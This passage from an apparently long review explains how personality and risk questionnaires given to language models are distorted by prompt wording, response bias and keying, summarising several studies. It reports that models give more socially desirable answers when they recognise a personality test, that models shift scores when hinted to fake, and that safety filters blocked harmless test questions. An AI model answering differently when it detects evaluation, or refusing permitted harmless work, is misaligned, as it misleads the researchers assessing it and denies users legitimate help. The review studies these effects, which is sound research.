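| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.57 |

With a single prompt, G cannot exceed 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, however many items the test has. Alpha does not reflect this limit, because the model × prompt effect is the same for every item within one prompt and is therefore counted as part of the true score. In this example, alpha with one prompt would be about 0.30/0.39, or 0.77, with 10 items and 0.97 with 100 items. A researcher could report excellent internal consistency for a ranking of models that would largely change under another prompt.

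G is the right coefficient for comparing models with each other. Claiming that a model is more agreeable than the average person requires a stricter one, the dependability coefficient, which also counts the overall effects of items and prompts as error. For example, a prompt that raises every model's agreeableness score by half a point doesn't change their ranking, but it could easily push them all above the human average.

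Kishore (2026) works through a similar case with simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* Here the models are the raters, and the things measured are 120 requests written by learners of English. When one model rated the requests five times with one prompt, the ratings agreed very well, with a median of 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of rater agreement. But G for a single rating was only 0.74 when other prompts and models counted as equally acceptable. Averaging five runs raised G to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate the method and are not findings about real models.

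No formula can determine which prompts count as equally acceptable, so the researcher has to decide. Under Kishore's rule, a rewording that adds a scoring criterion makes a different instrument. Personality questionnaires raise harder cases. Plisiecki and colleagues asked models to answer as themselves and also about their own "functional analog" of each human state. The two sets of scores correlated only 0.60 on one scale and 0.43 on the other. It seems more natural to treat the two prompts as different questions than to call this a large prompt effect.

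Prompt wording isn't always a large source of error. Messing applied the same approach to real data and found that, on a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. In a second analysis, where models judged whether responses were safe, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the main effect of prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Messing recommends a small pilot to identify the sources of error before the full study. On the exam questions, asking each question three times with one prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a pilot.

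The method needs a reasonable number of models, though. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied it to five models on four safety benchmarks, using four scaffolds, which are the prompts and software that steer a model through a task. The model × benchmark interaction made up about 59% of the random variance, so a model that did well on one benchmark often did relatively badly on another. The projected G for a larger study with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds was 0.51, but its confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so five models were too few to tell whether a combined safety score would be useless or very good.

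### Changing the prompt on purpose

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) describes PERSIST, the largest study of how changing the prompt affects personality scores. It covers more than two million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers ran nearly everything at temperature zero so that any variation would come from the changes they made.

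In the basic experiment, each model answered the questions one at a time in a single conversation. The researchers repeated this with the questions in 250 random orders and calculated the standard deviation of the answers to each question. They also varied other parts of the set-up, including the wording, with 100 paraphrases of each question.

| What changed | Effect on the variability of answers |
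|---|---|
| Question order | Lower in larger models, but still a standard deviation above 0.3 on a 5-point scale in models with over 400 billion parameters |
| Paraphrasing instead of reordering | Higher in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters; no significant difference in the 19 smaller ones |
| Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation | Higher in the 19 smaller models, lower in the four larger ones |
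| Persona | Lower for a Buddhist monk, higher for a schizophrenia profile |
| Reasoning before answering | Higher in most cases |
| Items rewritten to suit language models | No significant difference |

The most surprising result is that reasoning did not make the models' answers more consistent. Tosato and colleagues suggest that models produce different justifications on different runs, which lead them to different answers. The models were also generally more confident in their individual answers when they reasoned, so their confidence was a poor guide to their consistency. This comparison used a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models work badly at zero, and it also included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

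How much a standard deviation of 0.3 on one question affects a trait score depends on whether the answers shift together. The Big Five Inventory averages about nine items per trait. If a new question order shifts the nine answers independently, the trait score will have a standard deviation of 0.1. If it shifts them all together, the standard deviation stays at 0.3. Suppose the models' true extraversion scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The reliability would then be 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.80, in the first case and 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09), or 0.31, in the second. Tosato and colleagues list the lack of established reliability figures for these questionnaires among their study's limitations, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

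They conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. The evidence doesn't establish this, because it consists of questionnaire answers, the larger models were more consistent, and no human group took the questionnaire in 250 orders. At temperature zero, question order matters only if the model can see its earlier answers, so researchers can easily avoid the order effect by asking each question in a new conversation. They will still have to deal with paraphrasing, which added to the variability of the largest models.

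### Measuring the prompt against the persona

Variation of 0.3 points, or any other amount, is hard to judge without knowing how much the answers vary for the right reasons. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured both in one experiment. They gave each model five personas, which ought to change the answers. Four parts of the prompt also came in five equivalent versions each, mostly drawn from earlier research, and switching between these versions ought not to change the answers:

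- the wording of the persona
- the task instruction
- the wording of the item
- the symbols for the answer options, such as 1–5, A–E or I–V

Crossing all five factors gives 3,125 (5⁵) prompts per item. The researchers ran them on 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the same two questionnaires as PERSIST. They recorded the probability of each of the five answers instead of having the model write one.

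They compared such sets of probabilities using the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the number of scale points it travels. If one prompt puts all the probability on 4 and another puts it all on 5, the distance is 1. If the second puts it all on 1, the distance is 3. A measure that only checked whether the answers matched would treat these two cases alike.

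For the same persona and the same Big Five item, answers to two prompts meant to be equivalent differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 points, depending on the model. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did, even though labelling the options "A–E" instead of "1–5" seems to have nothing to do with personality.

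The researchers then worked out how much of the total variation each factor explained, by checking how much closer together the answers were when that factor stayed the same. The artefact share combines these figures:

artefact share = A / (A + P)

P is the share of variation that the choice of persona explains, and A is the sum of the shares that the four other factors explain. In an invented example, the persona explains 15% of the variation, the instruction 12%, the option symbols 8%, the item wording 3% and the persona wording 2%. A is then 25%, and the artefact share is 25/(25 + 15), or 62.5%. The calculation leaves out the other 60%, which comes from combinations of factors.

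For most models and most Big Five items, the artefact share was above 50%, so irrelevant changes affected answers more than the persona did. The persona mattered more in larger models, but the artefact share for some items was still above 50% at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artefact share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

These shares depend heavily on the choice of personas. One of the five is a 28-year-old who likes street photography, yoga and late-night coding and puts off reviewing her finances, which gives little indication of how she would score on psychopathy. If the five personas hardly differ on a trait, P will be small and the artefact share large, however well the model simulates them. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge this, and it probably explains some of the gap between the two questionnaires. Including one ruthless persona and one saintly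 one would surely have reduced the artefact share for the dark traits.

The study also looks at single items, while a researcher would normally average over a scale. Reading probabilities directly may exaggerate the problem too, since they don't always match the answers a model writes out. Schwager and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues (2025), who argue that measures of this kind inflate prompt sensitivity in general. The option symbols still shouldn't influence the answers, but the percentages apply to this set of personas, small models and scoring method. The researchers leave open whether large commercial models do better, which their design could test with repeated sampling in place of the probabilities.

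### A study that found stable profiles

A November 2026 study, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues gave 22 models 11 psychological inventories in Russian, covering personality, dark traits, aggression, attachment, anxiety and depression, and reported coherent and relatively stable profiles. Each model completed each inventory three times at each of two or three temperature settings.

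The researchers measured stability with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. About half of the models averaged 20% or less. The Russian model GigaChat was the most stable, at 7%, and DeepSeek-V4 the least, at 34%. Scores on the personality questionnaires were much steadier than scores for anxiety and depression. The researchers link this to a similar pattern in people, whose symptoms change more over time than their personalities do.

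For a given standard deviation, the coefficient of variation grows as the mean shrinks, which weakens that parallel. A standard deviation of 2 is 4% of a mean of 50 but 40% of a mean of 5. Some of the largest values came from symptom scales on which models scored close to zero. Fedorinina and colleagues point this out, but add that values above 200% also occurred on scales with higher means.

The more important limit is that every model received the same prompt for a given inventory. The researchers tried several prompts and, without looking at the scores, kept the one that produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. This was a sensible way to collect complete data, but the design can only show that the profiles are stable across repetitions and temperatures under that prompt. In generalizability theory's terms, the measured profile includes the whole model × prompt interaction.

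The same goes for the study's internal consistency. Alpha for the five Big Five Inventory-2 scales ranged from 0.749 to 0.885, which would be respectable in a human sample. But the prompt contained the full questionnaire, so a model's earlier answers could influence its later ones. The findings are therefore compatible with those of PERSIST and of Schwager and colleagues. A model's profile can stay much the same when a prompt is repeated and still change when the prompt does.

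### Getting it right every time

The same gap between repetition and rewording appears on tests with correct answers, including in the best models available at the end of 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change names, layout or other surface details but require the same skill.

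Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times and calculated the chances of a correct answer on a single try, four correct answers out of four on the same question, and 16 out of 16 across a family. They call the last figure a measure of reliability, but it isn't reliability in the psychometric sense, because a model that always gets a family's questions wrong is perfectly consistent and scores zero.

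| Model | One try | Same question, four tries | Whole family, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The strong models look nearly equal when scored on a single try. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on that measure, but by 29.4 when scored on whole families. A few of those points come from safety filters that blocked harmless questions.

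Requiring GPT-6.2 Astra to answer the same question correctly four times lowers its score by only 0.3 points, while requiring the same for the question's three variants lowers it by another 5.1. If its errors were random, it would get all 16 answers in a family (a question and its variants) right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Those questions are seldom in the same family, though. Among the top 12 models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing another in its family (intraclass correlation between 0.09 and 0.20). A researcher who asked only the original question, however many times, would miss most of the failures on its variants.

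Two features of the test complicate the comparison with personality questionnaires. First, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of slightly older models had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for ordinary easy questions. Second, some variants are harder than others. In one family involving spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. In generalizability theory, this would mainly be a difference in difficulty between questions, which lowers every model's score without necessarily changing the ranking.

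People answered the original questions in the final set correctly 90.8% of the time. But each person answered a question only once and never saw its variants, so nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 right.

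## Separating response bias from the trait

Meyer and colleagues present a measurement model that estimates how much of the difference between respondents comes from the trait and how much comes from response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content. A chatbot that answers 4 to every item, for example, gives consistent answers that don't measure the trait. In the study's panel of 56 language models, most of the difference came from response bias.

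### Two influences on every answer

The model describes one respondent's answer x to one item:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, such as 3 on a 5-point scale. The trait level θ is the answer the respondent would give to a forward-keyed item if only the trait, such as extraversion, affected it. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is positive if the respondent leans towards high answers and negative if the respondent leans towards low ones. The last term, ε, is noise.

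For a forward-keyed item, the two midpoints cancel and the answer is θ + b + ε. For a reverse-keyed item, it is 2m − θ + b + ε. The noise averages out over many items, so a respondent's expected means are:

forward mean F = θ + b

reverse mean R = 2m − θ + b

A higher trait level raises the average on forward-keyed items and lowers it on reverse-keyed ones, but response bias shifts both averages in the same direction. A respondent with a trait level of 4.5 and no bias should average 4.5 on the forward-keyed items and 1.5 on the reverse-keyed ones. A bias of −0.5 would lower both averages by half a point.

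Now take a whole group of respondents and calculate the covariance of F and R, which is positive if people with a high F tend to have a high R. The constant 2m makes no difference, so:

cov(F, R) = cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = −var(θ) + cov(θ, b) − cov(b, θ) + var(b) = var(b) − var(θ)

The two middle terms cancel, so the covariance is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias.

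The correlation gives the proportions as well. Meyer and colleagues assume that trait and bias are independent, which means that F and R both have a variance of var(θ) + var(b). The correlation r is then (var(b) − var(θ)) / (var(b) + var(θ)), and rearranging gives the share of the systematic variance that is due to bias:

bias share = var(b) / (var(θ) + var(b)) = (1 + r)/2

A correlation of −0.8 means a bias share of 10%, and a correlation of +0.6 means 80%.

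The same two means also provide estimates for each respondent. Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

estimated trait = m + (F − R)/2

estimated bias = (F + R)/2 − m

For the model that answers 4 to everything, F and R are both 4. Its estimated trait is 3 + 0 = 3, the midpoint, and its estimated bias is 4 − 3 = +1. On an all-forward scale, it would score 4, the same as a respondent who really has a trait level of 4. After rescoring, each reverse-keyed item contributes θ − b, so the expected score on a scale with a proportion p of reverse-keyed items is θ + (1 − 2p)b.

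| Reverse-keyed items | Score of a model that always answers 4 | Score of a respondent with trait 4 and no bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| All | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Meyer and colleagues coined the term "response orthogonality" for the proportion of items on which the trait and the bias push the answer in opposite directions. A scale is fully orthogonal when this proportion is one half. A scale with only reverse-keyed items is no better than one with only forward-keyed items, because the bias still distorts the score, but in the opposite direction.

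### What the models and the people answered

The researchers applied this to the IPIP-NEO-300, a free 300-item Big Five questionnaire in which 40% to 60% of each trait's items are reverse-keyed. They took answers from 20,993 people from an existing dataset. They also tested 56 instruction-tuned models, meaning models trained to act as assistants. Of these, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten were proprietary, including three versions of Claude and three of GPT-5.4. The researchers gave each model each item in a new conversation, at temperature zero.

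| Trait | Correlation of F and R, people | Correlation, all 56 models | Correlation without constant responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

People who agreed with "I worry about things" tended to disagree with "I keep my cool", but models that gave high ratings to statements like the first tended to rate statements like the second highly too. Response bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the systematic variance among people and 81% to 90% among models.

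Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items. They were mostly small, but one had 30 billion parameters. Without these five, the correlations (last column) correspond to bias shares of about 78% to 87%, so these models do not account for the result.

Larger open models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their median bias matched that of people for agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about double that of people for openness and extraversion, and fell in between for neuroticism. Their forward and reverse means were still positively correlated, though less strongly than those of the open models.

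The bias share is a ratio, so it would also be high if the models had nearly identical trait levels and only modest biases. This restriction of range affects any panel of similar chatbots, and it probably explains part of the contrast with people, who differ a great deal in extraversion. It can't explain all of the contrast, because the open models' biases were also large in absolute terms.

### Why consistency depends on the keying

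In this model, response bias also affects Cronbach's alpha. After rescoring, two items with the same keying have a covariance of var(θ) + var(b), because trait and bias both move their scores in the same direction, while two items with opposite keying have a covariance of var(θ) − var(b). All pairs on an all-forward scale have the same keying, so bias inflates alpha. On a balanced ten-item scale, 20 of the 45 pairs have the same keying and 25 have opposite keying, so bias slightly lowers alpha.

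An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Each item has a total variance of 1.

| Group | Trait variance | Bias variance | Noise variance | Alpha, ten forward items | Alpha, five forward and five reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly bias | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.94 | −0.12 |
| Mostly trait | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Reliability is a share of variance and cannot be negative, but alpha can be. A negative alpha means that the items tend to correlate negatively with each other once scored. With only forward-keyed items, the first group would have looked more reliable than the second.

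Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in real data. To the five personality scales they added 24 instruments for measuring risk preference, which an earlier research team had given to 1,507 people. An instrument here is a scale or task for a single attribute, so one questionnaire can supply several. The 29 instruments ranged from entirely forward-keyed to fully balanced. The higher an instrument's proportion of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation between its items tended to be (correlation −0.95, 95% confidence interval −0.98 to −0.90). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated 0.61 on average, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52.

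The same relationship was much weaker among people, at −0.41. Their answers were less consistent than the models' on the all-forward instruments and more consistent on the balanced ones. A researcher therefore learns very little from an alpha of 0.9 for a language model on an all-forward scale, because the models in this study reached such values mainly through bias.

The researchers checked whether the way they had asked the questions produced the result. They varied three things:

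- whether the model could see earlier items and answers
- whether it wrote an answer or the researchers read the answer probabilities directly
- whether the answer options came in the usual or the reverse order

In other versions, the models also received the answer histories of the 1,507 people. The correlation between keying and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten resulting conditions, and it was nearly the same for models above and below the median size of 7.5 billion parameters. The proprietary models were run only in the standard condition, so these checks apply only to open models.

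Another possible explanation is that the models misread negation. An extraverted model that overlooked the "don't" in "I don't talk a lot" would agree with the item, so its forward and reverse means would rise together without any response bias. There is good evidence against this explanation. Restricting the personality analysis to reverse-keyed items without negation changed the correlations by only −0.03 to +0.08. An impulsivity questionnaire in the battery also fitted the overall pattern, even though only one of its 30 items contains a negation.

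### Profiles that change with the items

If response bias drives a model's answers, its profile should depend on whether it is scored from the forward-keyed or the reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues scored 14 of the instruments both ways. The gap between the two scores is proportional to the estimated bias. The average absolute bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, and individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. For the profile of the average person, it was 0.09.

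That last comparison is unfair to the models. Averaging many people's answers cancels out their individual biases, because some people lean towards high answers and others towards low ones. A single person would usually have a larger gap than the averaged answers do. This problem doesn't affect the differences among models, which are large enough that a researcher could make many of these models look more or less neurotic by choosing mostly forward-keyed or mostly reverse-keyed items.

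Response bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain more about personality questionnaires, and how people answer them, than about risk instruments. A model could then give coherent answers because it has learned what coherent answers look like. Low bias on a well-known questionnaire therefore does not prove that the model has the trait.

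### Why choosing between gambles is no safer

Psychologists often prefer behavioural tasks to questionnaires because the tasks record what people do. In a typical risk task, a participant chooses between a sure payment and a gamble, and is scored on how often they choose the gamble. A person may win or lose money, but a language model is only writing an answer to a question with labelled options. Any preference for a label therefore affects the model's choice just as it would affect a rating.

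If the gamble is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will appear strongly and consistently risk-seeking. If the gamble is B in half the problems and A in the other half, the same model will appear to seek risk when the gamble is B and avoid it when the gamble is A. The equation for questionnaires applies here unchanged, with k indicating which option is the gamble.

In the study, consistency on the balanced behavioural tasks fell to around zero or below, as it did on balanced questionnaires. Only three of the 24 risk instruments are behavioural tasks, so the evidence is more limited than the total suggests. In one of the three, the position of the risky option also changes with whether the problem involves gains or losses. People often avoid risk when facing gains and seek it when facing losses, so inconsistent choices on that task need not indicate position bias. The study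 establishes that a behavioural task needs the same balancing as a questionnaire, but three tasks are too few to support its suggestion that models do worse on behavioural tasks than on self-reports.

### Agreement, labels and good impressions

The single term b covers more than one habit, and it misses one that matters a great deal. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements whatever they say. Option-label bias is a preference for a particular symbol or position, such as the letter A or the last option in a list. Social desirability is a tendency to give the answer that makes the respondent look good. They affect a pair of agreeableness items in different ways:

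| Tendency | "I sympathise with others" | "I insult people" | What the model counts it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Higher | Higher | Bias |
| Preference for the label 4 | Closer to 4 | Closer to 4 | Bias |
| Social desirability | Higher | Lower | Trait |

Reverse keying detects acquiescence and label preferences, but it can't detect social desirability, because the desirable answer to a reverse-keyed item is also the one a truly agreeable respondent would give. If a respondent whose true agreeableness is 3 shifts every answer one point towards the desirable side, they will answer 4 to a positively keyed item and 2 to a reverse-keyed one. The estimated trait is then 4 and the estimated bias is 0.

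Reversing the response scale, so that 1 means "strongly agree", distinguishes acquiescence from label preference. An acquiescent model will switch to low numbers, while a model with a preference for the number 4 will keep choosing it. Reversing the scale for every item does not separate either bias from the trait, and it did not change Meyer and colleagues' result. They propose reversing it for only half of the items, which nobody has yet tested. This should cancel a preference for numbers or positions, but not acquiescence, because a model that agrees with everything would still choose "agree" at either end of the scale.

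Attempts to find acquiescence in language models have had mixed results. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports a slight effect of 1.9 in the human direction for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and an effect of −11.9, in the opposite direction, for the 13-billion-parameter version. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five later models on questions about legal texts, worded in forms such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". Braun concluded that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

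Braun's counts look different when combined the way Meyer and colleagues combine forward and reverse means. An unbiased respondent should answer "yes" to exactly one question in each agree–disagree pair, or 3,394 times across the 3,394 English pairs. GPT-4o did so 3,335 times, so it was almost unbiased. The other four models leaned towards "yes", giving that answer between 4,076 and 4,414 times. Braun used a different baseline, the number of times each model chose the second option in a neutral A-or-B version. That works for the "agree" question, but "no" to the "disagree" question corresponds to the first option. The surplus of "yes" answers could be acquiescence, or the models may have had trouble with the word "disagree".

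Option-label bias, a preference for a label such as A regardless of the answer it marks, is easier to demonstrate. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from a US census survey and shuffled the answer options. An unbiased model would then choose each label equally often, for example A half the time when there are two options. All the models departed substantially from this, especially the smaller ones. When the results were averaged over the different option orders, the base models, which had not been trained as assistants, gave nearly equal probability to every answer, so their apparent demographic profiles came mostly from a preference for labels.

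Newer models are much less sensitive to position, at least on questions with a correct answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every exam question in the same position (A, B, C or D), then measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 56.9 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.2 points for GPT-5.2. In English, the gap nearly disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned at length before answering. It was not always as small in other languages. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, even when told to think step by step.

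These results probably understate the problem for personality tests. If a model has learned the capital of France, that learning strongly favors the correct option wherever it is listed. Nothing comparable favors 3 over 4 for "I like to go to parties", so even a weak bias toward one label could decide the answer.

Some of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested were biased towards high answers and others towards low ones, so the biases do not look like plain acquiescence. Training that rewards models for agreeing with users should push them all the same way. The biases were also stable within a model, especially across scales of the same questionnaire, so they are not noise. The researchers do not know what causes them.

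### Models that look better when the test is recognisable

The best-known early evidence of social desirability bias in language models comes from Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items appeared in each prompt. A prompt with 20 items gives a model much more evidence that it is taking a personality test than a prompt with one.

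GPT-4's scores moved as follows when the number of items per prompt rose from one to 20:

| Trait | One item | Twenty items | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11, downwards |

All eight models tested gave more desirable answers when shown ten items at once than when shown one. The change was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3, but only 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.18 for Llama 2. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell from five items that they were from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect as showing it five items at once. Paraphrasing the items or changing their order made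 little difference.

Salecha and colleagues also tested two rewritten versions of the questionnaire, one with only forward-keyed items and one with only reverse-keyed items. GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points on the forward-keyed version and 0.37 on the reverse-keyed one. If acquiescence alone had caused the shift, scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness would have fallen on the reverse-keyed version, but they still moved towards the desirable end. If desirability bias is equally strong in both versions, the average of the two shifts, about 0.57 points, roughly estimates the part that acquiescence cannot explain. However, the reverse-keyed version used negations, which may have weakened the effect for other reasons.

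Internal consistency would not have revealed any of this. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.8 for every scale.

The study also affects how to interpret the results of Meyer and colleagues, who presented each item in a new conversation. GPT-4's scores were closest to the midpoint in that condition, and Meyer and colleagues also found that their models clustered near it. Showing the whole questionnaire at once may well produce larger and more flattering trait scores without any increase in b.

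Later work found similar shifts on other questionnaires. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, had four OpenAI models from 2024 answer as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers became healthier when all the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. Both exceptions were on an alcohol questionnaire, where GPT-4o mini's answers indicated more drinking when all the items appeared together.

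O'Malley points out that the longer prompt could have had effects besides revealing that this was a test, such as prompting a more clinical style of answer. The single-item scores are also a doubtful baseline. The models answered the isolated depression items mostly near the middle of the scale, which in a person would suggest moderate to severe depression, and most members of the public do not have it. Part of the shift may therefore be a move from a default middle answer towards what a typical person would say, which for these questionnaires is also the desirable answer.

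Researchers sometimes try to measure social desirability bias from the trait scores themselves. In *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, Cadei and Internò (2025) added up published scores for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness for 31 models, subtracted neuroticism and extraversion, and found that the rescaled total rose with release date. They interpreted the rise as growing bias. But the total would also rise if newer models really were more conscientious, so it cannot distinguish bias from a real change in the trait. Cadei and Internò also treat extraversion as undesirable, whereas Salecha and colleagues treat it as desirable.

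### Asking models to fake

An experiment can separate social desirability from the trait by changing the incentive while keeping the respondent and the items the same. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, using 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. Each persona answered once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted all nine models' scores in the desirable direction on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

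The researchers then presented the same 60 statements as 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair concerned different traits, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated them almost equally desirable. The respondent had to choose the more accurate one, so it could not endorse every desirable statement. Only four of the 45 effects remained significant. The pairs recovered the personas' intended profiles somewhat less well than the single-statement ratings did, but in most cases the correlation was still at least 0.50. Some of that loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

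This remedies the problem that reverse keying doesn't fix. However, the experiment tested models that had been told to fake, so it doesn't measure how much a model distorts its answers without being told to.

Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, mainly used hints to elicit faking. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3, for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each trait had about 1,000 short scenarios, each with four possible reactions in random order, two typical of the trait and two not. A neutral prompt told the model that nobody would judge its answers. Other prompts told it that it was being assessed for a job at a psychological treatment centre, or by a court considering its return to society. Two "fake bad" prompts described a leadership post that involved harming employees and a court deciding between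 punishment and treatment, situations where darker traits or impairment might be an advantage.

Most models lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores in the "fake good" situations, more in the job setting than in court. The "fake bad" hints mostly raised these scores in the job setting but had mixed effects in court. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently, partly because several models already scored near zero and had little room to go lower. Explicit instructions, such as to project "a ruthless strategic profile", raised most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores by more than 70 percentage points in the job setting. GPT-4.1 left many items unanswered under these instructions, especially in the court setting, perhaps because of its safety training.

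The reactions were randomly ordered, so a preference for certain labels cannot explain these shifts. Whether the shifts should be called faking is less clear. A model told that it is applying for a job that involves harming employees may be playing the kind of person who takes such a job, and the neutral prompt gave it no such role. Either way, much of what such a test measures can depend on the situation described before the first item.

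### How far the conclusion reaches

Meyer and colleagues call the apparent psychological profiles of language models "largely a measurement artifact". The evidence strongly supports this claim for the differences between models on the instruments they used, but there are several reasons not to extend it further.

These results come only from models' default answers, so they may not hold for models playing a persona. Using temperature zero could also exaggerate a slight preference for one answer. This is less of a worry because the relationship between keying and consistency was just as clear in the conditions that used answer probabilities.

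The mix of models tested is a bigger limitation. Half of the open models had about 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and the study predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The ten proprietary models were less biased, though the researchers consider that group too small for separate statistical conclusions. The figure of 81% to 90% therefore can't be assumed to describe the chatbots that most people use.

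Forward and reverse items might also differ in how well they measure a trait, but that wouldn't make the correlation between their means strongly positive. Even in people, consistency falls somewhat as the share of reverse-keyed items rises, and psychologists have long debated whether those items are worse. But poor items would pull the correlation towards zero, and a strongly positive one requires something that pushes both means the same way.

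The measurement model is also deliberately simple, with no term for a preference for extreme or middle answers, though such preferences exist. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, a simulated employee's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 across items, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. A respondent who always picks the midpoint would have an estimated bias of zero and an unremarkable trait level, and balanced keying would not expose the problem.

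Meyer and colleagues do not conclude that language models have no dispositions. Items about parties or bodily thrills may be the wrong questions for a system without a body, and a test designed for models could reveal stable differences that these instruments miss. The word ratings that Kriegmair and Wulff collected already suggest such differences, because the models' peculiarities remain after allowing for a general tendency to rate high or low, the counterpart of b. These peculiarities account for 4.8% of the variance in ratings of how pleasant words are and 34.0% in ratings of how masculine or feminine words seem.

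## Factor structure and measurement invariance

If a questionnaire measures five traits, its items should form five groups, with stronger correlations within groups than between them. Psychologists check this with factor analysis. They use the same equations to check whether a test works the same way for two sets of respondents, which matters whenever a researcher claims that a chatbot is more agreeable than the average person.

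### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis treats each answer as the result of a few unobserved variables, called factors, plus something particular to the item:

x = τ + Λη + ε

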